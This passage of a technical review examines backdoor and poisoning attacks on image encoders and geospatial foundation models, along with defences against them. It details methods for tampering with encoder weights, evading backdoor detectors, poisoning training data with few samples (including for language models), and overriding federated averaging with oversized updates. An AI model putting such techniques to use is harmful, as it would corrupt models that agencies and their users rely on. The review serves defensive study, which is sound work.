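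Nearly all the evidence on backdoors comes from image encoders for everyday photographs. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no published backdoor in a geospatial foundation model. The attacks that Fu and colleagues describe in their overview of the field are adversarial examples, not backdoors.

### From two aims to a false flood map

The attacker starts with a clean encoder f and wants a tampered version f′ that moves triggered images and leaves the others alone. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, write both aims as one loss, the quantity that training reduces. In slightly simplified form it is

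L = − average of s(f′(x ⊕ t), z) − λ · average of s(f′(x), f(x))

Here x is a clean image, x ⊕ t is the same image with the trigger t added, and z is the embedding the attacker chose. The function s measures the similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The first term pushes the embeddings of triggered images towards z. The second keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those from the original encoder, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, the encoder could give every image the embedding z, which users would notice at once.

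The formula contains no label or mapping task. The attacker needs a collection of unlabelled images and a way to choose z. One picture of a dry field may be enough to choose z.

Suppose someone tampers with Prithvi in this way and republishes it, and a relief agency downloads the copy to map floods. The agency attaches a new decoder and trains it on the 446 labelled flood images. None of them contains the trigger, so the decoder receives normal embeddings and learns to tell water from land. The model also passes its tests. Later, the agency runs it on an image of a flooded valley that contains the trigger. The encoder produces embeddings that resemble those of a dry field, so the decoder maps the valley as land.

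A flood map is harder to attack than a single label, however, because the decoder receives a separate embedding for each patch. To hide the whole flood, the trigger would have to change the embeddings of nearly every flooded patch. If it changed only those of patches near it, the map would show a small dry area in the middle of the water.

*Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports high success rates for a backdoor attack on networks that label every pixel, including transformers, the type of network Prithvi uses. The attack manipulates the labels during training, so the result suggests that a flood-mapping model could hold a backdoor, but not that a backdoor would pass from a tampered encoder to a decoder trained on clean data.

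### Poisoned images and tampered encoders

An attacker can put a backdoor into an encoder in two ways. The first is to slip altered images into the pre-training data and rely on the developer's normal training to create the backdoor. The second is to take a finished encoder, tamper with its weights and publish the result. With the second method, the attacker can minimise the loss above directly, while with the first they can only choose some of the training data.

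Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, showed that poisoning can work on models like OpenAI's CLIP, which learn by matching images with their captions. They put a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image on 300 images and captioned them as a class of their choice. These 300 pairs made up 0.01% of a dataset of 3 million. The attack succeeded about half the time when the model classified images by comparing them with written class names.

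Users of geospatial foundation models usually train a classifier or decoder on the embeddings instead of classifying images by class name. Carlini and Terzis found that the backdoor could affect classification by class name but fail with a classifier trained on the same embeddings, so their 50% figure may overstate the danger for mapping.

*BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) was the first attack to tamper with a finished encoder. In the paper, the attacker is either a dishonest developer or a third party who downloads a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. The main experiments used small encoders and small photographs, with a white square as the trigger. Across six combinations of datasets, the attack success rate was between 95.0% and 99.7%. Accuracy on clean images usually changed by less than one percentage point.

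The attack's success depended heavily on the reference picture. It succeeded 99.7% of the time with one picture of a truck, but only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time with two others. The trigger makes every image resemble the reference picture, so the attack works only if the user's classifier classifies that picture as a truck. An attacker targeting flood maps would face the same uncertainty, because one decoder might classify a dark, wet field as land and another might classify it as water.

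Like VLOOD, the attack works without the original training data. When Jia and colleagues altered an encoder using photographs of food, which its training data did not include, the attack's success rate was still between 85% and 98%.

Tampering with the weights also gives finer control than poisoning. Wang and colleagues cite success rates of 62% and 85% for two poisoning attacks with hidden triggers, compared with 99% for BadEncoder. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, tried to use poisoning to make the encoder give triggered pictures the same embedding as one target picture. Carlini and Terzis's method raised the average similarity to the target from 0.23 to at most 0.27.

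### A tampered encoder inside a chatbot

Liu and Zhang then directly altered the weights of two encoders, CLIP from LLaVA-1.5 and EVA from MiniGPT-4. They chose encoders from vision-language models because developers often download such an encoder and leave it unchanged while they train the rest of the model. They wanted the full model to describe any picture containing the trigger as if it were the attacker's target picture, such as the Mona Lisa or a cat on a rug.

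The attack, called BadVision, has two stages. In the first, the attacker leaves the encoder unchanged and searches for a faint pattern that pulls the embedding of any picture towards the target. The pattern changes each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, so people are unlikely to notice it. In the second stage, the attacker keeps the pattern constant and adjusts the encoder. Because the pattern already pulls embeddings towards the target, the encoder needs less adjustment than it would for an arbitrary white square.

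The second stage uses the two aims in the formula and adds a third, avoiding detection. A backdoored encoder tends to become oversensitive, so other faint patterns can make its embeddings bunch together, and one detection method looks for this. Liu and Zhang therefore searched for such patterns during training and taught the encoder to respond to them as the clean encoder would. The attack used 5,000 photographs and, for CLIP, took eight hours and 27 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end GPU has.

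Liu and Zhang tested the encoders on 10,000 pictures from five datasets and counted a success when the chatbot's caption named the main subject of the target picture.

| Measure | CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | EVA encoder in MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target, clean encoder | 0.28–0.30 | 0.49–0.51 |
| Similarity to the target, tampered encoder and trigger | 0.85–0.86 | 0.76–0.77 |
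| Attack success rate with tampered encoder | 100% | 98–99% |
| Success of a faint pattern alone, clean encoder | 10–53% | 0–3% |
| Similarity of clean pictures' embeddings before and after tampering | 0.95 | 0.85–0.88 |

The fourth row is a control. A faint pattern with no backdoor fooled LLaVA in about a quarter of cases on average. The backdoor accounts for the rest of the effect on LLaVA and almost all of the effect on MiniGPT-4.

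The tampering lowered LLaVA's scores on clean pictures by four to five points on three captioning tests, for example from 91.2 to 86.6, and by less than one point on the five other tests. When the trigger was present, the score that was originally 91.2 fell to 1.6. Someone who had only the tampered encoder would probably not notice the drop on clean pictures, since 86.6 looks respectable unless compared with the original score.

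Liu and Zhang also put the tampered CLIP encoder into a larger version of LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, and the attack still succeeded every time without further training. One tampered encoder could therefore affect many models. If Prithvi behaved similarly, an altered copy could pass the same backdoor to separate models for floods, crops and burn scars, although a target that looks like a dry field would cause different errors in each.

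A simpler version of the attack uses no target picture and pushes the embeddings of images containing the trigger away from their normal values. It took two hours and cut the same captioning score to 2.4. In flood mapping, this might produce a nonsensical map, which an analyst would be more likely to question than a plausible map of dry land.

### Whether fine-tuning removes the backdoor

To see if users could remove the backdoor by accident, Liu and Zhang fine-tuned the tampered CLIP encoder with three passes over 30,000 clean pictures. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 94.7%, 94.0% and 93.8% on three test datasets. The similarity between triggered pictures and the target fell from 0.85 to 0.79.

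The review *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports that backdoors that act on embeddings can persist through different kinds of fine-tuning and in different tasks. The likely reason is that clean images never contain the trigger, so fine-tuning on them does not directly correct the encoder's response to it. The backdoor weakens only if changes made for other purposes happen to disturb it.

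The 94% figure is still weak evidence about satellite models because it comes from one encoder and one fine-tuning set-up, and the new pictures were everyday photographs, much like those CLIP had learned from. Liu and Zhang didn't repeat the test on EVA, which is closer to Prithvi because its pre-training also involved hiding parts of images. Fine-tuning for flood mapping changes both the task and the type of output, which might disturb the encoder more, but it uses only 446 images rather than 30,000, which might disturb it less. Users who freeze the encoder and train only a decoder leave the backdoor unchanged.

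There is some evidence that backdoors in general image encoders can carry over to satellite tasks. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in general photo-recognition networks and found that satellite-image classifiers adapted from them inherited the backdoor, with a success rate of 97% in one case.

The trigger may be more fragile than the backdoor. Liu and Zhang concede that ordinary image processing can destroy their faint trigger pattern. Resampling a satellite image could do the same, so an attacker would have to add the pattern after resampling or find one that survives it.

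### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

An attacker who publishes an encoder doesn't have to poison any of the developer's data, but for an attacker who does, the number of samples matters a great deal. Islam and colleagues altered 10% of their labelled images. The same share of Prithvi's 4.2 million pre-training samples would be 420,000 samples, or almost 1.7 million images, because each sample contains four dates. If backdoors always needed a fixed share of the data, a large archive would offer good protection.

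The number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model doesn't seem to grow with the size of the model or its training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 of them, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100.

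For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. In Prithvi's pre-training set, 250 samples would be 0.006% of the total, or one in 16,800.

Carlini and Terzis had found a similar pattern with captioned pictures, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. Adding 300 poisoned pairs had about the same effect in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With only 75, the effect held until the dataset reached about a million pairs and then weakened. They measured the effect by how similar the embeddings of patched pictures became, which is an indirect sign of attack success.

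Larger models offered no protection in that experiment either. Models with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, those with 5 million sometimes did, and those with 30 million always did. Prithvi's smaller version has 300 million. Its training program also goes through the data 400 times, so 250 poisoned samples would add up to 100,000 exposures. That repetition might make a small number of poisoned samples more effective.

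The strongest reason for doubt is that satellite images usually have no text. In the language experiment, each poisoned document put gibberish straight after the trigger, so a model trained to predict what comes next learned exactly the behaviour the attacker wanted. A false caption does much the same for a picture. Without labels or captions, the attacker can only put the trigger on pictures of the desired class, such as dry fields, and hope that the encoder learns to treat the trigger as a feature of that class.

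*Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (2026) describes poisoning images alone as harder than poisoning image-caption pairs. In *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) attribute the weak results of earlier image-only attacks partly to the fragile association between the trigger and the target object. Their attack works better because it exploits the random crops that some encoders learn to match. It is more relevant to models that compare two views of a place, such as AlphaEarth or Tessera, than to Prithvi.

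Where a model does learn from text, very few poisoned samples may be enough to change its output for one image. Carlini and Terzis made a model misclassify a chosen image 40% of the time by poisoning three of 3 million image-text pairs, without a trigger. The effect on AlphaEarth would probably be much smaller, because learning from text is only an auxiliary task there and the model receives many images of each place.

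The behaviour Souly and colleagues tested, producing gibberish, was also very simple. It requires less precision than turning water into land while leaving roads and houses in place, and they did not establish whether complicated behaviour needs more poison. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive the later training that developers normally give a chatbot.

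If a fixed number of poisoned samples is enough for an attack, small labelled datasets are in some ways easier to protect. In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) poisoned 50 of 50,000 labelled photographs and reached a success rate of 89% with a trigger covering 0.05% of each picture. Fifty images would be 11% of the flood dataset, and a careful reviewer would probably find some of them. In a dataset the size of EuroSAT, they would be less than 0.2%, so the 10% used in Islam's experiment may be far more than an attacker needs.

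### Masked pre-training on several bands

Shen and colleagues provide the closest evidence for Prithvi because they attacked encoders that learn by predicting hidden parts of a picture. The encoders were trained with either MAE, which hides 75% of the patches as Prithvi's software does, or CAE, which hides 50%. All the pictures were ordinary colour photographs.

They poisoned the pre-training data by adding a trigger to images of one class, without changing any labels. They also tampered with encoders that had already been trained. The table gives each method's attack success rate, with the rate for a clean encoder in brackets. CIFAR10 and STL10 have ten classes, and CIFAR100 has a hundred.

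| Method and test dataset | Poisoned data, one trigger per picture | Poisoned data, nine triggers per picture | Tampered encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE, CIFAR10 | 53% (50%) | 99% (57%) | 96% (10%) |
| MAE, CIFAR100 | 20% (4%) | 19% (2%) | 68% (1%) |
| MAE, STL10 | 29% (15%) | 98% (18%) | 99% (10%) |
| CAE, CIFAR10 | 27% (28%) | 52% (35%) | 90% (12%) |
| CAE, CIFAR100 | 9% (6%) | 14% (9%) | 66% (1%) |
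| CAE, STL10 | 12% (12%) | 16% (13%) | 96% (10%) |

A single trigger had little effect on most of the encoders. Shen and colleagues suggest that masking often hides it, so they tried nine copies. This helped a lot with MAE on two of the datasets. But CAE hides fewer patches and was harder to poison, so masking can't be the whole explanation. Success also depended on the trigger's pattern. Nine plain white squares succeeded only 7% of the time on STL10 with MAE, while one coloured pattern succeeded 63% of the time on STL10 but never on CIFAR10. An attacker who poisoned Prithvi's data could not easily know in advance which pattern would work.

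In this experiment, Shen and colleagues pre-trained on 20 classes from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and poisoned 4.5% of the pictures. ImageNet has about 1,280 pictures per class, so this was around 1,150 pictures, or most of one class. The same share of Prithvi's data would be 189,000 samples. Because the pre-training set was always the same size, the experiment does not show whether the count of 1,150 or the 4.5% share would apply to Prithvi.

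Satellite data that covers several dates can make a mark more likely to remain visible despite masking. A mark that appears on one date and fits inside one of Prithvi's patches is visible in about a quarter of the training passes. If it is in the same place on all four dates, as a permanent object on the ground would be, the chance that at least one copy is visible rises to 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Adding the mark to more bands would not raise this chance, because each patch includes all six bands and the software hides them together.

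Poisoning a masked model is probably less effective for mapping than for classifying photographs, though no one has measured the difference. During pre-training, a visible trigger could be a valuable clue that the hidden patches show a dry field. When the finished model maps a flood, no patches are hidden, so the encoder also receives the patches showing water. The trigger would have to outweigh that evidence across the whole flooded area.

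Tampering with a finished encoder should carry over to geospatial models much better. It worked on both masked methods in Shen's experiment, with success rates of 66% to 99%, and on EVA in Liu and Zhang's. A publisher can switch masking off while altering the weights, so masking does not prevent the attack. The attack's loss also works with any number of bands. Liu and Zhang had to keep their pattern faint so that people would not see it, but an attacker could hide a stronger one in Prithvi's three infrared bands.

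## Testing a downloaded encoder for backdoors

A mapping agency that downloads an encoder can start by computing the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the hash the developer published. A match rules out a doctored copy, but not a dishonest developer or poisoned pre-training data. If a stranger fine-tuned the encoder, the agency may have no trusted original to compare it with. The agency then has to look for a backdoor in the encoder's behaviour.

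### Why searching for a suspicious class fails

Neural Cleanse and similar tests check each output class for signs of a backdoor, but an encoder has no classes. The attacker may have chosen any embedding as the target, so there is no list of candidate targets to check.

If the agency tests only a flood classifier built on the encoder, it could miss a backdoor that affects other tasks. For example, a backdoor that makes the encoder treat images as ripe wheat might do nothing suspicious in a flood classifier and later ruin a crop map. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* therefore stresses scanning the encoder itself as well as the classifiers built on it. DECREE, an early test for encoders, searches for a trigger without using class labels and flags the encoder if the trigger is unusually small, so it is poorly suited to detecting faint patterns that cover the whole image.

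Three defences from 2026 instead check each incoming image to see whether the encoder gives it an abnormal embedding. They cannot clear an encoder in advance, because the agency's own clean images don't contain the trigger and can only be used to measure how often a defence raises false alarms. To catch an attack, the agency has to check every image it maps. It should also repeat any earlier tests after fine-tuning, because *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant until the encoder is fine-tuned.

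### Covering the image piece by piece

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more and more of an image and tracks how its embedding changes. A clean image's embedding drifts gradually because it depends on many parts of the picture. In a triggered image, the trigger dominates the embedding, so covering other parts changes it very little until enough of the trigger is covered. The embedding then jumps to one that reflects the rest of the picture.

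The software divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and blanks out the cells one at a time in random order. It stops after three quarters of them, because even clean embeddings change sharply when little of the picture is left. This produces about 190 versions of the image, and the encoder computes an embedding for each. The software then calculates a radius

r = s × (average distance between the first five embeddings)

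where the distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, and s is a scaling factor (5 for small encoders, 50 for large ones such as CLIP). A clustering program groups embeddings that lie within r of each other. In a triggered image the first five are almost identical, so r is tiny and the later jump splits the sequence into separate groups. The software flags any image with more than one group.

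BackdoorIDS requires only the encoder and the image. Huang and colleagues tested it against four attacks on five encoders, all with everyday photographs. The attacks were BadEncoder; BadVision; DRUPE, which makes the embeddings of triggered images resemble those of clean images; and BadCLIP, which uses an optimised patch. BackdoorIDS detected 83% to 97% of triggered images but also flagged 17% to 28% of clean ones.

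BackdoorIDS found 97% of the triggered images in the test on BadVision, whose faint pattern covers the whole image, but that test had only 100 triggered images. DeDe, an earlier method that tries to rebuild each image from its embedding, found 7% of them. For DRUPE, BackdoorIDS found 83%, which slightly understates how well it works because the attack succeeded on only 49% of the images that BackdoorIDS missed.

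A coarser 8-by-8 grid reduced false alarms on one version of CLIP from 26% to 7%, but it also reduced detection from 96% to 86%. Strong JPEG compression stopped the method from detecting BadCLIP on the same encoder, so an agency should check original files rather than compressed previews.

On one graphics card, the check took 0.03 seconds per image for the smallest encoder and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5's encoder, which is about the size of the smaller version of Prithvi. At 3.2 seconds each, 100,000 images would take about 90 hours, so an agency checking that many images a day would need four such cards.

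### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

*The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect encoder with others that the user trusts. It relies on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that capable models come to represent the world in similar ways even when trained separately. If so, a strong disagreement between the encoders about one image is a sign of tampering.

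The embeddings can't be compared number by number, because each encoder has its own format. Chen and colleagues therefore train a network that converts the suspect embedding and the trusted ones into vectors of equal length, hₛ and hₖ, and computes a score called the energy:

E = −α · (average cosine between hₛ and each hₖ) − β

The network learns α and β along with its other weights, training on clean photographs from ImageNet. It learns to give low energy to examples whose embeddings all come from the same photograph, and high energy to those where the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different one. Because these mismatches imitate a backdoor, training needs no triggered images. A backdoor might, for example, pair a dry field's embedding from the suspect encoder with a flood's embeddings from the trusted ones.

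Chen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal score, the average energy gap between mismatched and matched sets is at least the mutual information between the suspect and trusted embeddings (how much one reveals about the other). This guarantee applies only to random mismatches. Turning a flooded field into a dry one is a much smaller change than turning a dog into a banana, so an attacker who does the former could produce a smaller gap.

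Researchers disagree about how far the hypothesis holds. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that different models place the same images close together, but finds little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement of images. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds convergence in both. Comparing which images are close neighbours may be enough to expose a backdoor that crudely changes the subject an image is encoded as, but a subtle change is harder to judge.

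A second network can repair suspicious embeddings by moving them in 20 steps towards values that fit the trusted encoders. Chen and colleagues used DINOv2 and SigLIP2 as the trusted encoders and tested seven attacks on DINO, an encoder trained without labels. Repair reduced the average attack success rate from 99.2% to 3.4% and raised accuracy on triggered images from 0.6% to 66.5%, without reducing accuracy on clean images. In two attacks on CLIP, the success rate fell to zero, but accuracy on triggered images reached only 55%.

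The detection AUC, the probability that a triggered image gets a higher score than a clean one, was above 0.99 for two attacks examined closely. The paper does not give a false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold, the figure an agency would need. The agency could avoid alarms altogether by repairing every embedding, but its maps would then depend heavily on the trusted encoders.

Chen and colleagues also used four trusted encoders to test what happens when an attacker compromises some of them. Compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the attack success rate to 26%, while compromising any one of the other three left it at 0%. Compromising both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 raised it to 70%. The standard set-up uses only these two as trusted encoders.

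The user has to train the 12-layer scoring network for each suspect encoder and run two more encoders on every image. Repair adds dozens of runs of a similar network.

### Redrawing the image from its embedding

*DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, uses an image generator to turn the embedding back into a picture. The embedding of a clean dog photograph should produce another picture of a dog. If a trigger has changed the embedding to match the attacker's target, such as a banana, the generator produces a banana or a meaningless image.

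The user first fine-tunes the generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to accept the suspect encoder's embeddings in place of written prompts. This takes one pass through clean photographs from 900 ImageNet classes, and most of the generator stays unchanged. For each new image x, the generator then draws a picture x̂ from the embedding, and a trusted encoder φ (DINOv2) compares the two:

score = cosine of the angle between φ(x) and φ(x̂)

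The software flags the image if the score is below a threshold. Comparing pixels works much less well because the new picture has a different layout. For BadEncoder, the AUC was 0.93 with DINOv2 and 0.69 with pixel differences.

In tests of seven attacks on CLIP and ResNet-18, a small standard network, DEFUSE found between 75.5% and 98% of triggered images. DECREE found 0.1% of the triggered images made with BadEncoder. Of the images DEFUSE flagged, 77% to 92% contained a trigger. For the weakest rival methods, this share was about 50%, which suggests that half of the test images were triggered. If so, DEFUSE flagged roughly 8% to 23% of the clean images.

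Triggers are much rarer in practice. In a more realistic test, only 1% of the images were poisoned, and each defence could remove at most 10% of the dataset. DEFUSE found 93% of the poisoned images in one attack on CLIP, but only 39% of those made with BadEncoder. An additional classifier, trained using 10,000 clean images, raised this to over 99%. An agency with a handful of triggered images might have too few to train such a classifier.

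DEFUSE is the only one of the three defences with results on overhead images. On AID, it detected 80% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 2% of clean ones. On NWPU-RESISC45, another collection of aerial and satellite scenes, it detected 89% and wrongly flagged 10%. These results are encouraging because the generator had not been fine-tuned on any overhead images. However, they cover only colour images of whole scenes, and the team did not test a geospatial foundation model.

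Each check takes 20 to 30 generator steps. An attacker who knows the method can add noise that makes the redrawn picture look more like the original, which reduced the AUC to 0.78. Adding random noise before the check brought the AUC back up to 0.90.

### Training a clean model from suspect parts

An agency that gets both its encoder and its labelled images from strangers may have two backdoors. Instead of searching for poison, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, look for a small set of images and encoder parts they can trust and build a clean classifier from those. Their method, T-Core, has four stages:

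1. The software trains a classifier on the suspect images and records their positions in several layers of the network. It keeps the 1% of each class that stay in the largest cluster and have the most consistent neighbours across layers.
2. It expands this set to between a tenth and a fifth of the dataset. To do so, it trains the classifier on wrong labels for the trusted images and correct use of the remaining labels as given. The remaining images that the classifier then gets most badly wrong are nearly always clean, so they join the set.
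3. It deliberately damages the encoder's performance and uses the trusted images to find out which channels (groups of weights that respond to particular features) help to restore it. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the others.
4. It retrains the classifier and the reset channels, adding the images that look safest until it has used 90% of the dataset.

The method needs no clean images from elsewhere, but it assumes that poisoned images are a minority in every class. Zhang and colleagues tested five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets, mostly with ResNet-18 and small photographs. In 212 of 225 tests, stage 1 selected no poisoned images. The final attack success rate was below 10% whether the attacker had poisoned the encoder, the dataset or both with the same trigger. With a BadEncoder backdoor and clean traffic-sign images, filtering and retraining the encoder reduced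 the rate from 99.6% to 0.4%.

Accuracy often fell on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled images, because the method leaves a tenth of them unused. The flood dataset for Prithvi has 446 labelled images, so the 1% from stage 1 would be four or five images. Flood images also have a label for every pixel instead of one for the whole image, so stage 1 would need a new design. A crop or land-cover classifier with a dataset the size of EuroSAT is a better fit.

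### How the four methods compare

| Method | What the user needs | Result | False alarms | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIDS | The encoder and the image | Finds 83–97% of triggered images | 17–28% | About 190 encoder runs per image |
| Platonic Defense | Two trusted encoders and clean images | Average attack success falls to 3% on DINO and 0% on CLIP | No rate at a fixed threshold | Training a scoring network; two extra encoders per image |
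| DEFUSE | An image generator, a trusted encoder and clean images | Finds 75.5–98%; 80–89% on overhead images | 2–10% on overhead images | Fine-tuning the generator; 20–30 steps per image |
| T-Core | Labelled images, mostly clean | Attack success falls below 10% | None, as it checks no incoming images | Retraining the classifier and about 10% of the encoder |

The results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. DeDe's detection rate varied with the set-up, from 89% of BadEncoder images in Huang's tests to about 70% in the DEFUSE team's tests, which used larger images.

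### Thirteen bands and radar

BackdoorIDS is the easiest of the three image checks to adapt to satellite data, because it can blank out a grid cell in all 13 bands at once, or in a radar image. For Prithvi, it would have to cover the same cell on all four dates, or a trigger might remain visible on one of them. The false-alarm rate would have to be measured again, because ordinary satellite images may look suspicious to this check. In an image of open sea with one ship, covering water changes the encoder's output very little, but covering the ship may change it sharply, much as covering a trigger would.

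The Platonic Defense and DEFUSE depend on DINOv2, SigLIP2 and Stable Diffusion XL, which take or produce colour pictures and were trained mostly on ordinary photographs. With a 13-band image, the agency could give the trusted encoder only the red, green and blue bands. This might still expose a trigger hidden in infrared, because the trigger would affect only the downloaded encoder's embedding. But the two encoders could also disagree on clean images. Infrared reveals crop stress and wet soil that a colour picture barely shows, so a good satellite encoder should sometimes differ from DINOv2.

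Radar provides no colour picture to use. An optical image of the same place could be used instead, but agencies often use radar for floods because clouds block the optical view. DEFUSE would need a generator that can produce radar images and an encoder that can compare them.

A substitute for DINOv2 would have to accept the same bands or radar signals, come from a different developer and recognise the changes that matter to the agency. OlmoEarth is one candidate, though no one has tested it in this role. Two satellite encoders may share training data, so an altered image in a common archive could affect both. *Towards Consistent Geospatial Representations* (2026) is about aligning one encoder with many geospatial foundation models, which may make comparisons between encoders easier. AlphaEarth's published embeddings could serve as a reference for forests or cities, but they are annual, so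 they can't confirm a week-long flood.

An agency with a trusted satellite encoder good enough to check the suspect one could use the trusted encoder for its maps instead. The Platonic Defense therefore makes most sense if the suspect encoder is clearly better at the task than the trusted one.

All three checks also use one embedding for the whole image, while a flood map uses one for each patch. A backdoor that hides a single flooded village may hardly change the whole-image embedding. The agency would have to compare embeddings patch by patch, which requires many more comparisons and raises the chance of a false alarm.

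### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose an agency checks 100,000 image tiles a day, ten of which contain a trigger. If the check detects 95% of triggered tiles and falsely flags 1% of clean ones, it will catch nine or ten triggered tiles and flag about 1,000 clean ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The table assumes that an analyst needs one minute per alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Time to review them | Share of alarms that are real |
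|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 minutes | 49% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 17 hours | 0.9% |
| 2% (DEFUSE on AID) | 2,000 | 33 hours | 0.5% |
| 26% (BackdoorIDS on one version of CLIP) | 26,000 | 430 hours | 0.04% |

At 1%, two analysts would spend their whole day on alarms. On most days there would probably be no triggered tiles, and the analysts might start to dismiss alarms without looking.

For floods, analysts could review fewer flagged tiles by checking the model against a rough water map, made without a neural network by a simple formula that compares green and infrared light. They would review only the flagged tiles where this map shows water and the model shows land. They would miss floods that the formula also fails to detect, such as water under trees.

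The agency should measure the false-alarm rate on its own tiles before relying on any of these methods. If 300 randomly chosen clean tiles produce no alarms, it can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.01%, it would need about 30,000 clean tiles with no alarms.

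## Poisoned updates when organisations train together

Instead of downloading a stranger's encoder, several organisations could train one together. Federated learning lets them do so without pooling their images. A central server sends every participant the same model. Each participant trains it for a while on its own images and returns only an update, which is the change in every weight. The server then averages the updates and adds the result to the model:

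new model = old model + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / n

Here Δᵢ is the update from participant i, and n is the number of participants. The server sends out the new model and the next round begins.

Rao and colleagues recommend federated learning for geospatial foundation models because the owners of location data are often unwilling to share it. *Towards Privacy-preserved Pre-training of Remote Sensing Foundation Models with Federated Mutual-guidance Learning* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why institutions cannot simply combine their archives: the security of geographic information, storage costs and commercial competition. The team simulated ten institutions with about 800,000 unlabelled images and pre-trained encoders of 28 to 197 million parameters. After fine-tuning, accuracy on NWPU-RESISC45 rose from 94.5% with two participants to 96.3% with all ten. *FedEU* (2026) applies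 federated learning to the next stage, fine-tuning large vision models for mapping.

Tan and colleagues assume that all ten institutions are honest. If one is not, the server cannot check its images or labels, because it receives only a model update, which is a long list of numbers.

### How one participant can shift the average

When ten agencies train a model together by averaging their updates, one dishonest agency can override the other nine. For example, if nine agencies send an update of +1 for one weight and the tenth wants the average to be −5, it can send −59, because (9 × 1 − 59) / 10 = −5.

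Now suppose the server shrinks every update larger than 2 to size 2. The −59 becomes −2 and the average is (9 − 2) / 10 = +0.7, close to the +1 it would be if every agency were honest. The limit is less effective against a group. With three dishonest agencies the average falls to +0.1, and with four it is −0.2, so the weight moves in the wrong direction.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used oversized updates to plant backdoors. In a photo classifier, one attacker in a single training round made the backdoor work every time immediately afterwards. In a word-prediction model with 80,000 participants, eight attackers achieved a 50% success rate. Matching that rate by only altering training data took 400 attackers.

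Some of these backdoors were triggered by features already in the image. The photo classifier, for example, could learn to mislabel every car with a racing stripe. A satellite model might learn to ignore buildings with a certain kind of roof, and the attacker would not have to edit any images after training.

According to *Fake or Compromised?* (2024), plain averaging is nevertheless the only rule that working federated systems use. Limiting the size of updates is a simple improvement. For a real model, the size is the length of the whole update, ‖Δ‖, calculated by squaring the changes in all the weights, adding them up and taking the square root. The server replaces each update with

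Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖ / M)

where M is the limit. Updates smaller than M stay as they are.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested whether limiting the size of each update stops poisoning, using handwritten digits from 3,383 people. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a size below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy, but a limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise.

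In each round of that test, one of the 30 participants (3.3%) was an attacker. The attack became much weaker when fewer than 1% of participants were malicious. A group of ten agencies with even one malicious member is well above that level, at 10%.

The server also has to choose the limit without knowing which updates are honest. *RoFL* (2021) bases it on the median size, because one huge update can distort the average but barely affects the median. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) also uses the size of the smallest update, since a malicious update reduced to the median size may still be larger than some honest ones.

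### Why triggers are hard to find in radar images

*Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents NADAFD, a defence for networks that identify vehicles and ships in radar images. These networks are small classifiers, not geospatial foundation models.

A radar satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes. Each pixel combines echoes from many small surfaces, which reinforce or cancel one another and give the image a grainy texture called speckle. Speckle multiplies the true brightness, so bright areas vary more than dark ones. Hou and colleagues model it with a Gamma distribution, in which a pixel of average brightness μ typically deviates by μ/√L, where L is the number of looks (separate measurements averaged into one image). With three looks, a pixel with an average brightness of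 100 typically deviates by about 58, so speckle would hide a trigger that changed it by 10.

Radar images also have most of their energy in low frequencies, the broad patches of light and dark, so a faint trigger hidden there makes only a small relative difference. Photographs share this property, and the wavelet trigger for optical images also relied on it, so speckle is the difficulty more specific to radar.

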